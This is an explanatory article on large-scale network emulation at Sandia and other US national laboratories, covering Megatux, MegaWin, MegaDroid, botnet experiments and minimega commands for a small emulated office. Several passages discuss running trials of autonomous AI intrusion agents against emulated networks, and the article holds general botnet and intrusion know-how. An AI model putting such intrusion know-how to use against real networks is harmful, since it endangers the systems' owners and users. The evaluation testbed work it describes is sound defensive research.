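# Large-scale network emulation at US national laboratories

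## What network emulation is and why national laboratories built it

Network emulation means studying a computer network by building a working copy of it from virtual machines, which are software computers that run the same operating systems and programs as physical ones. Engineers use the copies to test defences, train staff and observe attacks without touching the original network. Since 2009, Sandia National Laboratories and other US national laboratories have built emulated networks, some with a million endpoints (emulated computers, phones or other devices). Sandia calls its combined programme of emulation and data analysis Emulytics.

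### An office made of virtual machines

*Emulytics at Sandia* (Gabert, 2018) illustrates the parts of a network with a small example, the fictional ACME Corporation, which occupies four buildings. Internet traffic enters through a gateway and passes through a firewall to building 7, where the IT staff work. From there the network branches to the executives in building 3, the data centre in building 10 and the general staff in building 2. ACME's critical staff work in the basement of building 2, behind their own router. An intruder at monitor.evil.com, a machine outside the gateway, would have to get through the gateway, the firewall and three routers to reach the basement.

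To copy this office, a builder makes one virtual machine for each router, server and desktop. A physical computer, called a node when it is part of a cluster, runs a program called a hypervisor, which divides the computer's processors and memory among the virtual machines. The *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes each virtual machine as holding a guest operating system and its applications, with the hypervisor controlling the flow of instructions between the guests and the hardware. The copies of the desktops in ACME's basement therefore run ordinary Windows, including its flaws.

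A container is a lighter alternative. It virtualises the operating system instead of the hardware, giving each application a separate view of one shared system (Souppaya, 2017, *Application Container Security Guide*). Containers start quickly and take little memory, so they suit ACME's web servers. They are poorly suited to emulating a Windows desktop on a Linux node, because everything in a container relies on the node's Linux kernel.

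To connect the virtual machines, each node runs a virtual switch, a program that passes network traffic between them and attaches a number to each piece of traffic. Machines whose connections share a number form a virtual local area network, or VLAN, and receive only each other's traffic. If the link between ACME's gateway and firewall is number 101 and the link between the firewall and building 7 is number 102, the gateway can reach building 7 only through the firewall, even if all three are running on one node. Traffic keeps its number on the physical cables between nodes, so the office can span several nodes. Vugrin, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Threat Modeling & Validation*, connected their test network this way using minimega, Sandia's tool for launching virtual machines. Separate sets of VLANs also let several copies of ACME, all with the same internal addresses, run side by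 side without exchanging traffic.

Doing this by hand for a hundred machines would take days. Orchestration software works from a written description to launch the endpoints, connect them, record what happens and remove everything afterwards. *Emulytics™ Overview* (Taylor, 2015) reports that nearly all experiments were running within minutes, usually limited by how long the guest operating systems took to boot.

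### What each kind of model gives up

Emulation is one of several ways to answer questions about ACME, and it suits some questions better than others. *Science and Engineering of Cybersecurity by Uncertainty quantification and Rigorous Experimentation (SECURE)* (Pinar, Tarman and colleagues, 2021), the final report of a large Sandia project, advises experimenters to ask specific questions. "Will our intrusion detection software work efficiently?" is too vague to test. A better question is how many alerts the software will raise in 60 seconds while an attacker scans the network's ports (the numbered points at which a computer accepts connections) with a given tool at given settings.

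| Model of the ACME office | Hardware | Software | Pace | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office network itself | Real | Real | Real time | A test can stop people working |
| Physical testbed | Real, representative of the office's | Real | Real time | Every new design means buying and rewiring |
| Emulation | Virtual | Real | Real time | Loses hardware quirks; overloaded nodes distort results |
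| Simulation | Abstract code | Abstract code | Can be faster than real time | Leaves out whatever its programmers left out |
| Mathematical model | Equations | Equations | Usually fastest | Needs the important variables to be known already |

Realism, cost and time all decrease from the top of the table to the bottom. The biggest difference is between emulation and simulation. A network simulator such as ns-3 keeps a list of coming events ("packet reaches building 7 at 2.013 seconds") and jumps its clock from one to the next, so it can simulate a quiet night at ACME in moments. But its firewall is a set of rules that somebody wrote to imitate a real one, so it won't reproduce a flaw that nobody knows about. An emulated firewall will have that flaw because it runs the same program as the real product.

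A mathematical model goes further in the same direction. Suppose that harmless traffic sets off ACME's detector at random, at an average rate of λ false alerts per second. Over t seconds the expected number is λt and, if the alerts arrive independently, the chance of none is e^(−λt). With λ at 0.05, a minute brings three false alerts on average, and about one minute in twenty passes without any. This calculation takes almost no computing, but it is only as good as the value of λ and the assumption of independence, which a burst of scanning would break. With an emulation, nobody needs to know λ beforehand, because one can run the detector and count the false alerts.

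Emulation still involves assumptions, and they are harder to see than those in an equation, which are written out. Gabert listed what a builder fixes, knowingly or not, for every device: the version of the operating system, every setting of every service, the hardware down to its circuits and the initial contents of its memory, and the way people use it. Changing a single bit can put the whole model into a different state.

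Builders can also mix the types. *Cyber security analysis testbed* (2010) describes a Sandia testbed that joined real, emulated and simulated components in one experiment. If ACME's firewall is the component in doubt, for example, builders could connect the actual firewall to an otherwise virtual office network.

### Why emulation runs in real time, and what that demands

An emulated network runs in real time because it runs real programs. ACME's mail server needs a certain number of processor instructions to handle a message, and the hypervisor cannot skip any of them. Programs also rely on the clock. A browser stops waiting for an unresponsive server after a set number of seconds, and a port scanner determines whether a firewall is blocking a port partly by how long it has waited for a reply. If the clock ran faster but the processor did not, those waits would end too soon.

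An hour of ACME's day therefore takes an hour to emulate, and the practical way to get more results is to run more copies at once. This leads to oversubscription, which means placing more virtual machines on a node than its processors or memory can serve without distorting the results. Gabert warned that an oversubscribed model may give significantly different output. Overloading a computer can change the results of an emulation, whereas it only delays those of a simulation. Sandia built a tool called Staghorn that freezes an entire emulated network, including its network and disk activity, and later restores it. Staghorn helps with debugging and resetting experiments, but it does not make the virtual machines run faster.

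Two runs of ACME at identical settings will differ slightly, even on a node with spare capacity, because packets arrive in a different order or one process happens to start before another. Pinar and colleagues therefore recommend running most cyber models several times at each setting. Each run is called a replicate. If the detector raises five alerts in one replicate and nine in the next, a drop from nine to five after adding a firewall rule is not yet evidence that the rule works.

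Fidelity is how closely a model matches the real system in the ways that matter to the question being asked. An emulated ACME with the right firewall rules on slow virtual hardware is good enough for learning which machines a scanner can reach, but not how many packets per second the firewall can handle.

Sandia's researchers borrowed two more terms, verification and validation, from physics and engineering. Verification means checking that the emulation works as its builders intended, for example that the basement connects only through building 2 and that every virtual machine gets the processor time it needs. Validation means checking, against a real or independent system, that the model is accurate enough for its intended use. In Gabert's procedure, the experimenter starts with the model's purpose, then chooses which quantities to compare, a real system to compare them with, a measure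 of the difference and a threshold for acceptable agreement. ACME could pass verification but fail validation if every part ran as designed and the design left out half the traffic on the real network.

### Sandia and the beginnings of Emulytics

Sandia is a federally funded research and development centre. A subsidiary of Honeywell operates it for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Its workforce in fiscal year 2025 was 16,320, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Numbers 2025* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) puts the laboratory's costs that year at $4.84 billion. Outside customers, including other federal agencies, paid for $1.40 billion of that.

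Customers of that kind usually want an answer about their own system, so research into whether the method can be trusted needs other funding. At Sandia, an important source has been Laboratory Directed Research and Development, or LDRD. The laboratory adds a percentage to the cost of nearly all its work and spends the money on projects it chooses. The Department of Energy reviews each project and must concur before work starts. Sandia's rate in fiscal 2025 was 5.48 per cent, which raised $265.38 million for 536 projects. Most projects are small, with a median of $445,000 according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Laboratory Directed Research and Development 2025 Annual Report* (2026), but a category called Grand Challenges, which included SECURE, pays for large teams from several disciplines.

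Emulytics grew out of dissatisfaction with the way people studied computer security. In March 2009, Armstrong, Mayo and Siebenlist argued in *Complexity Science Challenges in Cybersecurity* that existing methods of analysis and design had failed to curb the number or scope of malicious attacks, and proposed treating computer networks with the tools of complexity science. The name Emulytics was in use by that November, for a talk on emulating large botnets (networks of hijacked computers under one attacker's control). Armstrong and Rinaldi's *Emulytics* followed in March 2010.

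*Emulytics™ at Sandia National Laboratories* (Urias, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2015) gives the clearest account of the programme's aims: to build large networks of very different devices quickly, to use them for both controlled experiments and free exploration, and to collect and analyse the resulting data. It also explains why the alternatives were inadequate. Analysts can try only the most benign tests on an operational network, since any disruption may have severe consequences. Physical testbeds are expensive, slow to build and hard to maintain; they serve a single purpose and usually reproduce a small part of the system of interest. Simulation often requires new code for each device, and that code is sometimes buggy and seldom accurate until someone has extended and validated it.

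Gabert recounts that a US defence research organisation wanted an internet-like environment of more than 100,000 virtual machines running Windows and Linux, and that no national testbed was large enough to provide one.

Gabert describes a case that called for emulation because the defenders could not experiment on a live network. Name servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, had come under an amplification attack, in which small forged queries produce large replies that flood someone else. The defenders stopped the attack with three countermeasures, then wanted to know which had helped most and whether the three together would hold against a larger attack. Testing this on working name servers would have meant attacking them again, so the Sandia team emulated the network and steadily raised the load. In the emulation, one of the countermeasures, turning off query logging,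 made matters significantly worse when used alone. The team also measured request and response loads on real servers, with logging on and off, and compared them with the emulated loads. Without this comparison, the finding could have been an artifact of the model.

A nuclear weapons laboratory had a further reason to expect results from this approach. The United States assesses its nuclear stockpile with computational experiments instead of test explosions, and Pinar and colleagues name that work as their inspiration. They also concede that computer networks are drastically different from physical systems. The difference matters because a weapons physicist starts from equations that hold everywhere, and no such equations exist for ACME's network.

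Researchers made faster progress building the networks than validating them. Urias and colleagues called validation a major challenge and their own approach limited. They reused models that had held up in similar work and compared early results with operational systems. Four years later, the LDRD study *Quantifying Uncertainty in Emulations* (Crussell, Brown and colleagues, 2019) still described the match between emulations and real systems as an open area of research, as people were increasingly using emulations to answer operational questions.

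An AI intrusion agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a network intrusion with little or no human direction. A trial is one complete attempt by such an agent in a freshly reset network, scored by fixed rules. At ACME, a trial might start the agent on monitor.evil.com, stop it after four hours, and count a success only if it had read a particular file in the basement. Agents and emulated networks vary from run to run, so measuring an agent's success rate would take many trials, each starting from an identical copy of the office.

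## A million virtual machines in Megatux and MegaDroid

Sandia built its first very large emulations solely to run a whole botnet at its natural size and observe its behavior. Ron Minnich and Don Rudish, computer scientists at the laboratory's site in Livermore, California, wrote a set of tools for this called Megatux and used it in 2009 to boot a million Linux virtual machines at once. Their colleagues later emulated Windows desktops (MegaWin) and Android phones (MegaDroid).

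### From a laptop to a supercomputer

Floren's *MegaTux* (2012) dates the start of the project to 2007, when the team was running clusters of 100 virtual machines on a laptop. Minnich and Rudish write in *Ten Million and One Penguins* (April 2010) that they wanted to test cluster management software without using a real cluster. Each virtual machine's system image was only 8 megabytes, so the laptop could boot all 100 in 30 seconds. A supercomputer with 1,000 nodes might hold 1,000 virtual machines on each node, or a million in total, and a botnet seemed a good first use for them.

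They next booted 5,000 virtual machines on a 70-node cluster and released a simple worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. They modelled it on the Morris worm, which had spread across the early internet in the late 1980s. *Approaches for Scalable Modeling and Emulation of Cyber Systems* (Mayo, Minnich and colleagues, 2009) gives 80 nodes for the same experiment. The abstract of *Using Emulation and Simulation to Understand the Large-scale Behavior of the Internet* (2008) calls the attack a proof of concept. By then the team had also captured a copy of the bot behind Storm, a large spam botnet, and hoped to run it later.

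*Experiences booting one million virtual machines* (Minnich, Rudish and colleagues, 2010) lists a further step in 2008, with 50,000 virtual machines on the 128 nodes of a cluster called Talon. But Sandia's 2009 press release, *Sandia computer scientists successfully boot one million Linux kernels as virtual machines*, gives the previous limit as 20,000.

The million-machine run took place in late June 2009, according to Route Fifty's *Sandia supercomputer boots a million virtual machines*, and used all of Thunderbird, a Dell cluster at Sandia's Albuquerque site. Each node ran 250 virtual machines with 25 megabytes of memory each, or about 6.25 gigabytes per node. Sources differ on the number of nodes. The press release and Mayo and colleagues' table of settings both give 4,480. Minnich and Rudish give 4,660 in their abstract and 4,600 in their text, their 2010 talk gives 4,460, and Floren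 gives 4,400. The best supported figure is 4,480, because it appears in the only document that lists the run's settings. All of these counts put the total above a million, since 4,480 nodes would hold 1,120,000 machines and even 4,400 would hold 1,100,000.

Minnich and Rudish then moved to Hyperion, a test cluster at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and put four times as many virtual machines on each node. With 1,024 on each of 985 nodes, the total was 1,008,640. An earlier abstract, also titled *Ten million and one penguins*, gives 550,000 for Hyperion. The abstract has a lower document number than the full paper, so the team had probably reached 550,000 when they submitted it and a million soon afterwards. The full paper describes the configuration that generated 1,008,640 machines but doesn't report how many booted.

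The largest run was on Jaguar, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Combining HPC and Virtual Machines to understand Internet-scale phenomena* (Minnich, Rudish and colleagues, 2011) reports booting 4.5 million virtual machines on 7,816 nodes in 18 minutes, or about 576 per node.

### Fitting a thousand machines on a node

Memory was the main limit on how many virtual machines a node could hold, and the choice of hypervisor made a large difference. The team tried three. Xen was fast, but it needed a lot of supporting software and proved fragile outside a full Linux desktop. The team expected KVM to work best because it uses virtualisation features built into newer processors. However, KVM relies on a second program, QEMU, to imitate disks, screens and network cards, and each virtual machine needs its own running copy of QEMU, which takes up at least 8 megabytes.

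Lguest, a small hypervisor from IBM, uses paravirtualisation, in which guests run a modified kernel (the central program of an operating system) that calls the hypervisor directly instead of relying on imitated hardware. A complete Lguest machine, with its supporting code, occupied 12 megabytes, barely more than QEMU alone.

Lguest machines also started faster. In the 2010 talk, 500 Lguest machines took 180 seconds to start, while 500 KVM machines took more than 1,200. The gap was smaller on the newer nodes in the paper, where 1,000 machines started in under a minute on Lguest and under two minutes on KVM. But Lguest could run only 32-bit systems, and compiling an operating system kernel inside it took nearly 120 seconds, compared with 12 on Xen. Some Lguest machines failed for reasons the team never found, and Minnich and colleagues conceded that KVM was more reliable. They chose Lguest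 anyway because they wanted as many machines as possible and could tolerate losing a few.

The Linux inside each machine also had to be small. Mayo and colleagues describe cutting a standard system to under 10 megabytes while keeping the same kernel code as other Linux distributions. The machines had no disks, so all their files were in memory, and one compact program called BusyBox replaced many of the usual Unix commands. The team also had to patch a network driver that tried to reserve about 40 megabytes inside a machine that had 20.

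A thousand virtual machines also have to share a few processor cores. An ordinary kernel wakes many times a second to check for work, and a thousand kernels doing this would keep a node constantly busy. The team therefore used kernels without this tick, so an idle machine could sleep until it had work. A node running over a thousand idle machines was close to 100 per cent idle.

### Controlling a million machines without a list

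On Thunderbird, each virtual machine started in a fraction of a second. Rudish told Route Fifty that the bottleneck was reading a configuration file a million lines long. Cluster software normally works from such lists, but a table with the names and addresses of a million computers takes more than 50 megabytes, about twice the memory of a Thunderbird virtual machine.

VMatic, Megatux's tool for preparing a run, replaced most of the lists with rules. The experimenter writes a file of a few dozen lines that specifies the nodes, the number of virtual machines per node, the memory for each and the first network address. VMatic turns this file into a system image, which every node loads over the network when it boots. Each node then computes its own settings and those of its virtual machines.

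For example, if the first node uses the addresses beginning 1.0 and the second uses those beginning 1.1, then the 256th uses 1.255, the 257th uses 2.0, and the 300th uses 2.43. Each range has 65,536 addresses, more than enough for 1,024 machines. Each node can calculate its range from its position, and since all the nodes do this at the same time, configuring 985 of them takes about as long as configuring one. Each node also acts as router and name server for its own machines, which keeps traffic between them off the physical network. Minnich and Rudish call this approach computational configuration. The file still had to list the numbers of Hyperion's nodes, which were irregular and based on the nodes' positions in the racks.

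Running a command on a million virtual machines at once was harder. The team's existing tool, XCPU, did not scale, so on Thunderbird they used a script that started each command on the nodes, which then started it on their virtual machines. They later wrote xproc, which arranges the nodes in a tree. The first √N of N nodes to contact the root become supervisors, and the root assigns each later node to one of them. For Hyperion's 985 nodes, this would mean about 31 supervisors with about 31 nodes each. Each node passes the command to its own 1,024 virtual machines, so no computer has to control more than about a thousand others.

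The command travels in a bundle with the program libraries it needs, and the bundle disappears from the node when the command ends. Virtual machines on the same node read one shared copy instead of receiving 1,024 separate ones. If a supervisor fails, its nodes go back to the root to get a new supervisor. Some of this was still a plan in April 2010, when the team wrote in its slides that it had run out of time and was fixing the nodes' roles in advance. A later version, gproc, copied a one-gigabyte file to a 520-node cluster about ten times faster than the standard copying tool, SCP.

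Collecting data raised the same problem in the opposite direction. The team wanted one reading per second from each of ten million machines, which at about 128 bytes per reading is 1.28 gigabytes every second. In an earlier version, 50,000 machines had each sent a small message to a central collector, and the load overwhelmed both the network and the file server. Pushmon, the replacement, has each virtual machine report to its own node. The node combines the reports and passes them up a tree, with calculations along the way to reduce the traffic. For instance, a node could send one total instead of 1,024 readings.

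### What broke

The Thunderbird run crashed several of the cluster's support systems. An Ethernet switch keeps a table of which cable leads to each computer's hardware address, and a million addresses overflowed it. The team gave each node its own block of network addresses and set up fixed routes between the nodes, so the switches had to keep track of only the nodes. This required about 4,600 routes on each of about 4,600 nodes, or some 21 million in all.

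InfiniBand, the fast network that many supercomputers use for scientific calculations, could not handle nodes that rebooted so often, so the team did not use it. The remote consoles, which let administrators control nodes from a distance, were unreliable and ran at 1,200 baud, the speed of an early modem. When they failed, somebody had to walk to the cluster and press the reset buttons, once 512 of them. Other tools had built-in limits. One program stopped at 600,000 nodes, a limit that its programmer had named UNLIMITED, with a comment that nobody would ever have a cluster that big.

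Rare faults also become routine at this size. If one boot in 100,000 fails, about ten machines will be missing from a run of a million. (Floren's slide gives 100, which is the figure for ten million.) The 2010 talk reports one success and one failure in the attempts to reach a million machines on Thunderbird.

A few missing machines do little harm to a botnet study, since thousands of computers join and leave a large botnet every hour. A missing machine matters more in a trial of an AI intrusion agent on a small office network, where it might be the file server the agent is supposed to reach. At the same failure rate, about one trial in a thousand on a 100-machine office network would start with a machine missing. Orchestration software for such trials would need to check each copy of the network before starting, whereas Megatux's designers chose not to worry about individual machines.

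### Windows desktops

Much of the malware the team wanted to study ran on Windows. Sandia Lab News' *Peeling the onion of malware* describes a proposal to boot a million Windows machines and quotes an estimate that hardware able to run 1,000 Linux machines would run only 10 Windows machines. Because Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code, the team couldn't modify the kernel for Lguest and had to use KVM.

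They built a cluster called KANE from 520 desktop PCs with Intel Core i7 processors and 12 gigabytes of memory. The PCs cost about $900 each, and the whole cluster cost less than $500,000. *Large-scale Botnet Analysis on a Budget*, a 2011 paper by Minnich, Sweeney and colleagues, explains how they fitted Windows on to it. They started from Windows Embedded, an edition for specialised devices, and replaced the standard desktop with a simpler one. They also booted one virtual machine almost completely, froze it, and started all the others from the frozen copy, giving each its own network settings as it started. This cut the start-up time per machine from about two minutes to a few seconds.

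Each machine still needed 512 megabytes of memory, so 200 of them would have needed about 100 gigabytes on a node that had 12. The team used a Linux feature called KSM, which scans the memory of all the virtual machines on a node and keeps a single copy of any identical blocks. When a machine changes a shared block, it gets a private copy. New machines filled the memory faster than KSM could merge identical blocks, so the team modified KSM to concentrate on the newest machines and launched them ten at a time. They eventually ran 200 on one node.

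Floren reports a total of just over 65,000 virtual machines across the whole cluster, and both 2011 papers report 62,000, about 119 per node. The number is often given as 100,000, including in Linkletter's *One million virtual machines on the march*, but that is probably the cluster's capacity. With 200 machines each, 520 nodes would hold 104,000, and one of Floren's slides describes the steps for booting 100,000 copies of Windows 7.

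### Android phones

MegaDroid followed in 2012 on the same cluster, with 300,000 virtual machines running Android. Each node hosted about 577 of them, with roughly 21 megabytes of physical memory per virtual machine, which was possible because KSM worked well with Android. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia builds self-contained, Android-based network to study cyber disruptions*, Keith Vanderveen, the manager of the department responsible, expected MegaDroid to be useful mainly for finding problems that arise when large numbers of smartphones interact. Vanderveen also planned to study leaks of private data.

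A phone's behavior, unlike a desktop's, depends on where it is. The team generated location data for an imaginary person moving around a city and fed it into the GPS input of a virtual phone, whose software handled it just like real GPS data. The phones also needed signals from nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile phone masts, but the team had implemented only some of these by mid-2012. Floren suggested running popular location-based apps on a city's worth of phones as they "walk" around. The researchers could connect the phones to a network with name servers, web servers and a chat server, isolated from Sandia's other networks and the internet.

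David Fritz, another member of the team, told Route Fifty's *How to secure 300,000 smart phones?* (2012) that the networks could be running in about ten minutes, and that Sandia planned to release the software for anyone with a cluster of ordinary PCs. Sandia did release the software's successor, minimega.

### Does a botnet study need so many machines?

All these runs were based on the belief that large botnets behave differently from small ones. Minnich and Rudish put the minimum size for this at tens of thousands of infected machines. A researcher quoted in Sandia Lab News said that some things that happen among a million machines are invisible "even with 10,000 instances", but gave no example.

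Mayo and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the only way to find out what a botnet will do is to run it at scale. They treat a botnet as an array of automata, simple machines that each follow fixed rules and react to their neighbours. Results by Turing, Rice and Gödel imply that no general method can predict what an infinite array of automata will do.

This conclusion does not follow. Real botnets are finite, and the lack of a general method does not make any particular botnet unpredictable. The theorems also give no reason to expect that 100,000 machines will behave in ways that 1,000 do not. If botnets were as unpredictable as the argument requires, a run with one million machines would be a poor guide to a botnet of two million.

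One of the report's own examples seems to weaken the case for scale further. In the sandpile model from physics, grains of sand land at random on a grid. When the pile in one cell exceeds a limit, it spills on to the neighbouring cells, which may then spill too. The sizes of these avalanches follow a power law, meaning that the number of avalanches of size s is proportional to s^(−τ) for some constant τ. Mayo and colleagues point out that a harmless-looking network protocol with similar rules would produce avalanches of messages. The warning is useful, but the same power law holds on small grids up to the largest avalanche that fits. A small network would therefore be enough to reveal the pattern, though a large one would be needed to observe the biggest avalanches.

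A better argument for scale is based on load. In *The case for in-the-lab botnet experimentation*, Calvet, Davis and colleagues (2010) ran a Waledac spam botnet of close to 3,000 bots on 98 servers in an isolated laboratory, including its command and control, the system through which an attacker directs the infected machines. According to the *Budget* paper by Minnich and colleagues, the experiment exposed a bottleneck in the command traffic. This probably explained why Waledac's operators had given all the bots the same encryption keys and stopped signing their commands, choices that other researchers had taken for mistakes. Calvet's team said they would have missed this without thousands of bots.

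If a botnet's command server can handle 100 requests a second and each bot contacts it every 30 seconds, 3,000 bots are enough to saturate it, while 300 use only a tenth of its capacity. The number of bots needed to saturate a server is its capacity divided by each bot's request rate, so it varies from one botnet to another. An experimenter with too few machines could also reduce the server's capacity in proportion, as long as nothing else in the botnet depends on the number of bots.

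Calvet and colleagues also tested a defence known as a sybil attack, in which defenders flood the botnet with fake members. They found that it could work against Waledac, but used so many resources that it partly defeated itself. They then repeated it with different settings to improve it. Sandia's team reasonably objected to experiments of this size because botnets with hundreds of thousands of members might behave in ways that 3,000 bots do not reveal. Running the same botnet with, say, 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 members would show whether some behaviour appears only in the larger runs. Sandia had the hardware to do this, but none of its papers on Megatux or MegaWin reports such a comparison.

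### What each machine lost

Sandia reached these totals by using larger clusters and running more virtual machines (VMs) on each node. Compared with the Waledac experiment, Thunderbird had about 46 times as many nodes and 8 times as many VMs on each, while Hyperion had 10 times as many nodes and 34 times as many VMs on each.

| Run | Guest system | Virtual machines | Nodes | Machines per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
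| Waledac experiment, 2010 | Windows | About 3,000 | 98 | About 30 |
| Thunderbird, 2009 | Linux | 1,120,000 | 4,480 | 250 |
| Hyperion, 2010 | Linux | 1,008,640 | 985 | 1,024 |
| Jaguar, by 2011 | Linux | 4,500,000 | 7,816 | About 576 |
| KANE (MegaWin), 2011 | Windows 7 | 62,000 | 520 | About 119 |
| KANE (MegaDroid), 2012 | Android | 300,000 | 520 | About 577 |

Densities like these work while most of the virtual machines are idle. If every bot on a node starts sending spam at once, they all compete for the same few processor cores, and the botnet sends less spam than a real one would. But botnet researchers want to observe attacks, when all the bots are busy. Sandia later measured how overloaded nodes distort results, but the Megatux papers do not include such measurements. Monitoring used the same scarce resources, and Minnich and colleagues acknowledged in *Combining HPC and Virtual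 Machines* that they could collect only limited information from each machine without disturbing the experiment.

Memory merging also depends on the machines being nearly identical, but real networks are mixed. Mayo and colleagues write that many computers escaped the Morris worm because the internet of the time ran such varied systems. An emulation made of 62,000 copies of one Windows image lacks that protection, so a worm would probably spread through it more easily than through a real network. The network's layout was also artificial. Each node routed traffic for its own machines and had a direct route to every other node, whereas internet traffic crosses many networks with different speeds and delays.

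Malware might also behave differently on the trimmed version of Windows than on an ordinary computer. It often checks whether it is running in a virtual machine, and may change its behaviour or refuse to run if it is. It may also fail because a component is missing. The team ran some Windows malware on Linux instead, using Wine, a program that imitates Windows. One bot, Spybot, had a deliberately malformed file header that Windows accepted but Wine rejected, so the researchers had to remove the bot's protection by hand before it would run. Wine is also unsuitable for studying malware that spreads through flaws in Windows itself, because it does not contain Microsoft's code. The team planned to compare the contents of the trimmed and full systems, and how individual bots behaved on each.

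For trials of AI intrusion agents, many small networks would be more useful than one giant one. The 62,000 Windows machines on KANE would be enough for 620 copies of a 100-desktop office. An agent that works on a few computers at a time would leave most of the others idle, which suits running many virtual machines on each physical one. But the MegaWin machines had none of the documents, saved passwords and email that intruders use to get from one computer to the next, and adding different contents to each machine would leave less identical memory for KSM to merge.

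### What the runs revealed about botnets

The million machines on Thunderbird did not contain a botnet. Minnich told SC Media in 2009 (*Researchers simulate a botnet of 1 million zombies*) that the team had built only the foundation and would run a botnet in a three-year phase starting that October. Linux Pro Magazine's *Million Linux Kernels Simulate Botnet*, relying on another news site, reported that the experiment had already produced results on how botnets arise, but the laboratory's own publications do not support this claim.

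The first bot the team ran at scale was Sandbot, a prototype they wrote themselves. *MEGATUX*, a 2010 poster by Minnich, Armstrong and colleagues, describes Sandbot as based on the sandpile model, with each virtual machine as a cell on a grid. The poster includes a map of Sandbot's activity and a view of the network as its controller would see it. A home-made bot is useful for testing the tools, but researchers can't use it to learn anything about criminal botnets that they did not already know or assume.

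By 2011 the team had captured a copy of a real botnet, Virut, and run it on the 62,000 Windows machines. Virut takes its orders through internet relay chat, an old system of public chat rooms. Both 2011 papers report that the bots registered with the chat server and that the researchers could send them commands. This was a useful check that Virut would run on the trimmed Windows and that the network could carry its traffic. But neither paper reports how fast the botnet responded, how much traffic it produced, how it coped with losing members or what might have stopped it. In the Department of Energy's online copy of *Combining HPC and Virtual Machines*, the performance section contains only a note to get the numbers from a colleague. The run was well above the size at which Minnich and Rudish expected new behaviour to appear, but the papers do not describe any.

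The MegaDroid announcements likewise describe what researchers would be able to study and report no findings about phones. In 2012 Floren listed applications for the platforms as work in progress. In *Emulytics and IoT at Sandia*, Fritz (2017) proposed booting millions of internet-connected devices such as those in the Mirai botnet, which had infected about 600,000. Fritz justified the scale in almost the same words that Minnich and Rudish had used in their 2010 talk.

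## How minimega, phenix and FIREWHEEL build and run a network

Sandia's researchers started minimega, the successor to Megatux, in 2012 because they found existing tools, mainly the private-cloud package OpenStack, slow and hard to modify. According to Sandia's slides *minimega* (2016), the tool began as a simple manager for KVM virtual machines. The team added virtual networking and remote control of guests in 2013, Android in 2014 and Linux containers in 2015. Two other Sandia tools, phenix and FIREWHEEL, describe complete experiments and usually rely on minimega to launch them.

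Minimega is a single program file with no database or configuration file. To run it on a cluster, a user starts it on one node and types `deploy launch node[1-3]`. Minimega then copies itself to the other nodes and starts there. The copies find one another by broadcasting on the local network and form a mesh, which passes messages along the shortest route. The mesh has no central node, so a user can send a command to the whole cluster from any node.

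If a minimega node fails, its neighbours look for new connections. Sandia National Laboratories' *minimega Quickstart* explains that the designers expected users to oversubscribe their clusters so heavily that nodes would regularly drop out and rejoin. This design keeps the control system working on an overloaded cluster, but it does not make the experiment running there more accurate.

### Ten machines, from description to teardown

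A cut-down version of the ACME office has ten machines: six Windows desktops, a web server, a mail server, a router that doubles as the firewall, and the intruder's machine, monitor, on the outside. These commands describe and launch it:

```
namespace acme1
ns queueing true

vm config memory 4096
vm config vcpus 2
vm config disk windows.qcow2
vm config net OFFICE
vm launch kvm desk[1-6]

vm config memory 2048
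vm config vcpus 1
vm config disk linux.qcow2
vm config net OUTSIDE
vm launch kvm monitor

vm config disk minirouter.qcow2
vm config net OUTSIDE OFFICE DATA
vm launch kvm gate

vm config filesystem webfs
vm config net DATA,00:00:00:00:10:01
vm launch container web

vm config filesystem mailfs
vm config net DATA,00:00:00:00:10:02
vm launch container mail

vm launch
```

Each `vm config` line sets one property for the next machine and all later ones until another line changes it. The six desktops therefore need only one description, and monitor needs new lines only where it differs from them. However, a machine can accidentally inherit a setting, such as the previous machine's disk.

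The names OFFICE, OUTSIDE and DATA stand for virtual networks. Minimega assigns each name an unused VLAN number and connects the machines through Open vSwitch, an open-source virtual switch. A user can also choose the number directly, for example to connect the emulated office to a physical firewall attached to VLAN 500 on the cluster's switch.

The web and mail servers are containers, which is fine for measuring load. In an intrusion trial they should be KVM virtual machines, because a container shares its node's kernel, and an attack on that kernel would reach the node itself.

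With queueing on, minimega holds all ten machines until the final `vm launch`, then assigns each one to the least loaded node. By default, it measures load as the number of virtual processors already assigned to a node relative to the node's physical processors. The ten machines have 16 virtual processors, so three identical empty nodes would get five or six virtual processors each. The command `ns schedule dry-run` prints the plan beforehand, and the user can move machines by hand, pin one to a node or limit how many others share its node.

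This method treats an idle desktop and a busy one alike. Even the least loaded node may have no spare capacity. An experimenter who cares about timing has to check actual use, which `vm top` reports for each machine.

The machines launch in a paused state, which leaves time to start recording before the first packet:

```
capture pcap vm gate 0 outside.pcap
vm start gate

router gate interface 0 10.250.0.1/24
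router gate interface 1 10.30.2.1/24
router gate interface 2 10.30.10.1/24
router gate dhcp 10.30.2.0 range 10.30.2.100 10.30.2.200
router gate dhcp 10.30.10.0 range 10.30.10.100 10.30.10.200
router gate dhcp 10.30.10.0 static 00:00:00:00:10:01 10.30.10.11
router gate dhcp 10.30.10.0 static 00:00:00:00:10:02 10.30.10.12
router gate fw default drop
router gate fw accept out 2 10.30.10.11:80 tcp
router gate fw accept out 2 10.30.10.12:25 tcp
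router gate commit

vm start all
```

The first line saves every packet that crosses the router's outside connection, numbered 0 because minimega counts from zero. The router runs minirouter, a small program that sets up addresses, routes and firewall rules inside a virtual machine. Sandia National Laboratories' *Module 30* explains that Sandia wrote minirouter because its earlier choice, the VyOS router, typically managed only about 1 gigabit per second. The `fw` lines block all traffic between the three networks except web requests to one server and mail to the other. Nothing takes effect until the `commit` command runs.

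The `dhcp` lines assign network addresses. Monitor's address is instead fixed in its disk image. Each of the two servers gets the same address in every run because the script fixes the hardware address of its network card. minimega gives the desktops' cards random hardware addresses, so desk3 may have a different network address in every run. For exact replicates, the experimenter would have to fix the desktops' hardware addresses too.

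The next commands limit the speed of the outside connection and check that the firewall works:

```
qos add monitor 0 rate 10 mbit
qos add gate 0 rate 10 mbit
cc filter name=desk1
cc test-conn tcp 10.30.10.11 80 wait 10s
```

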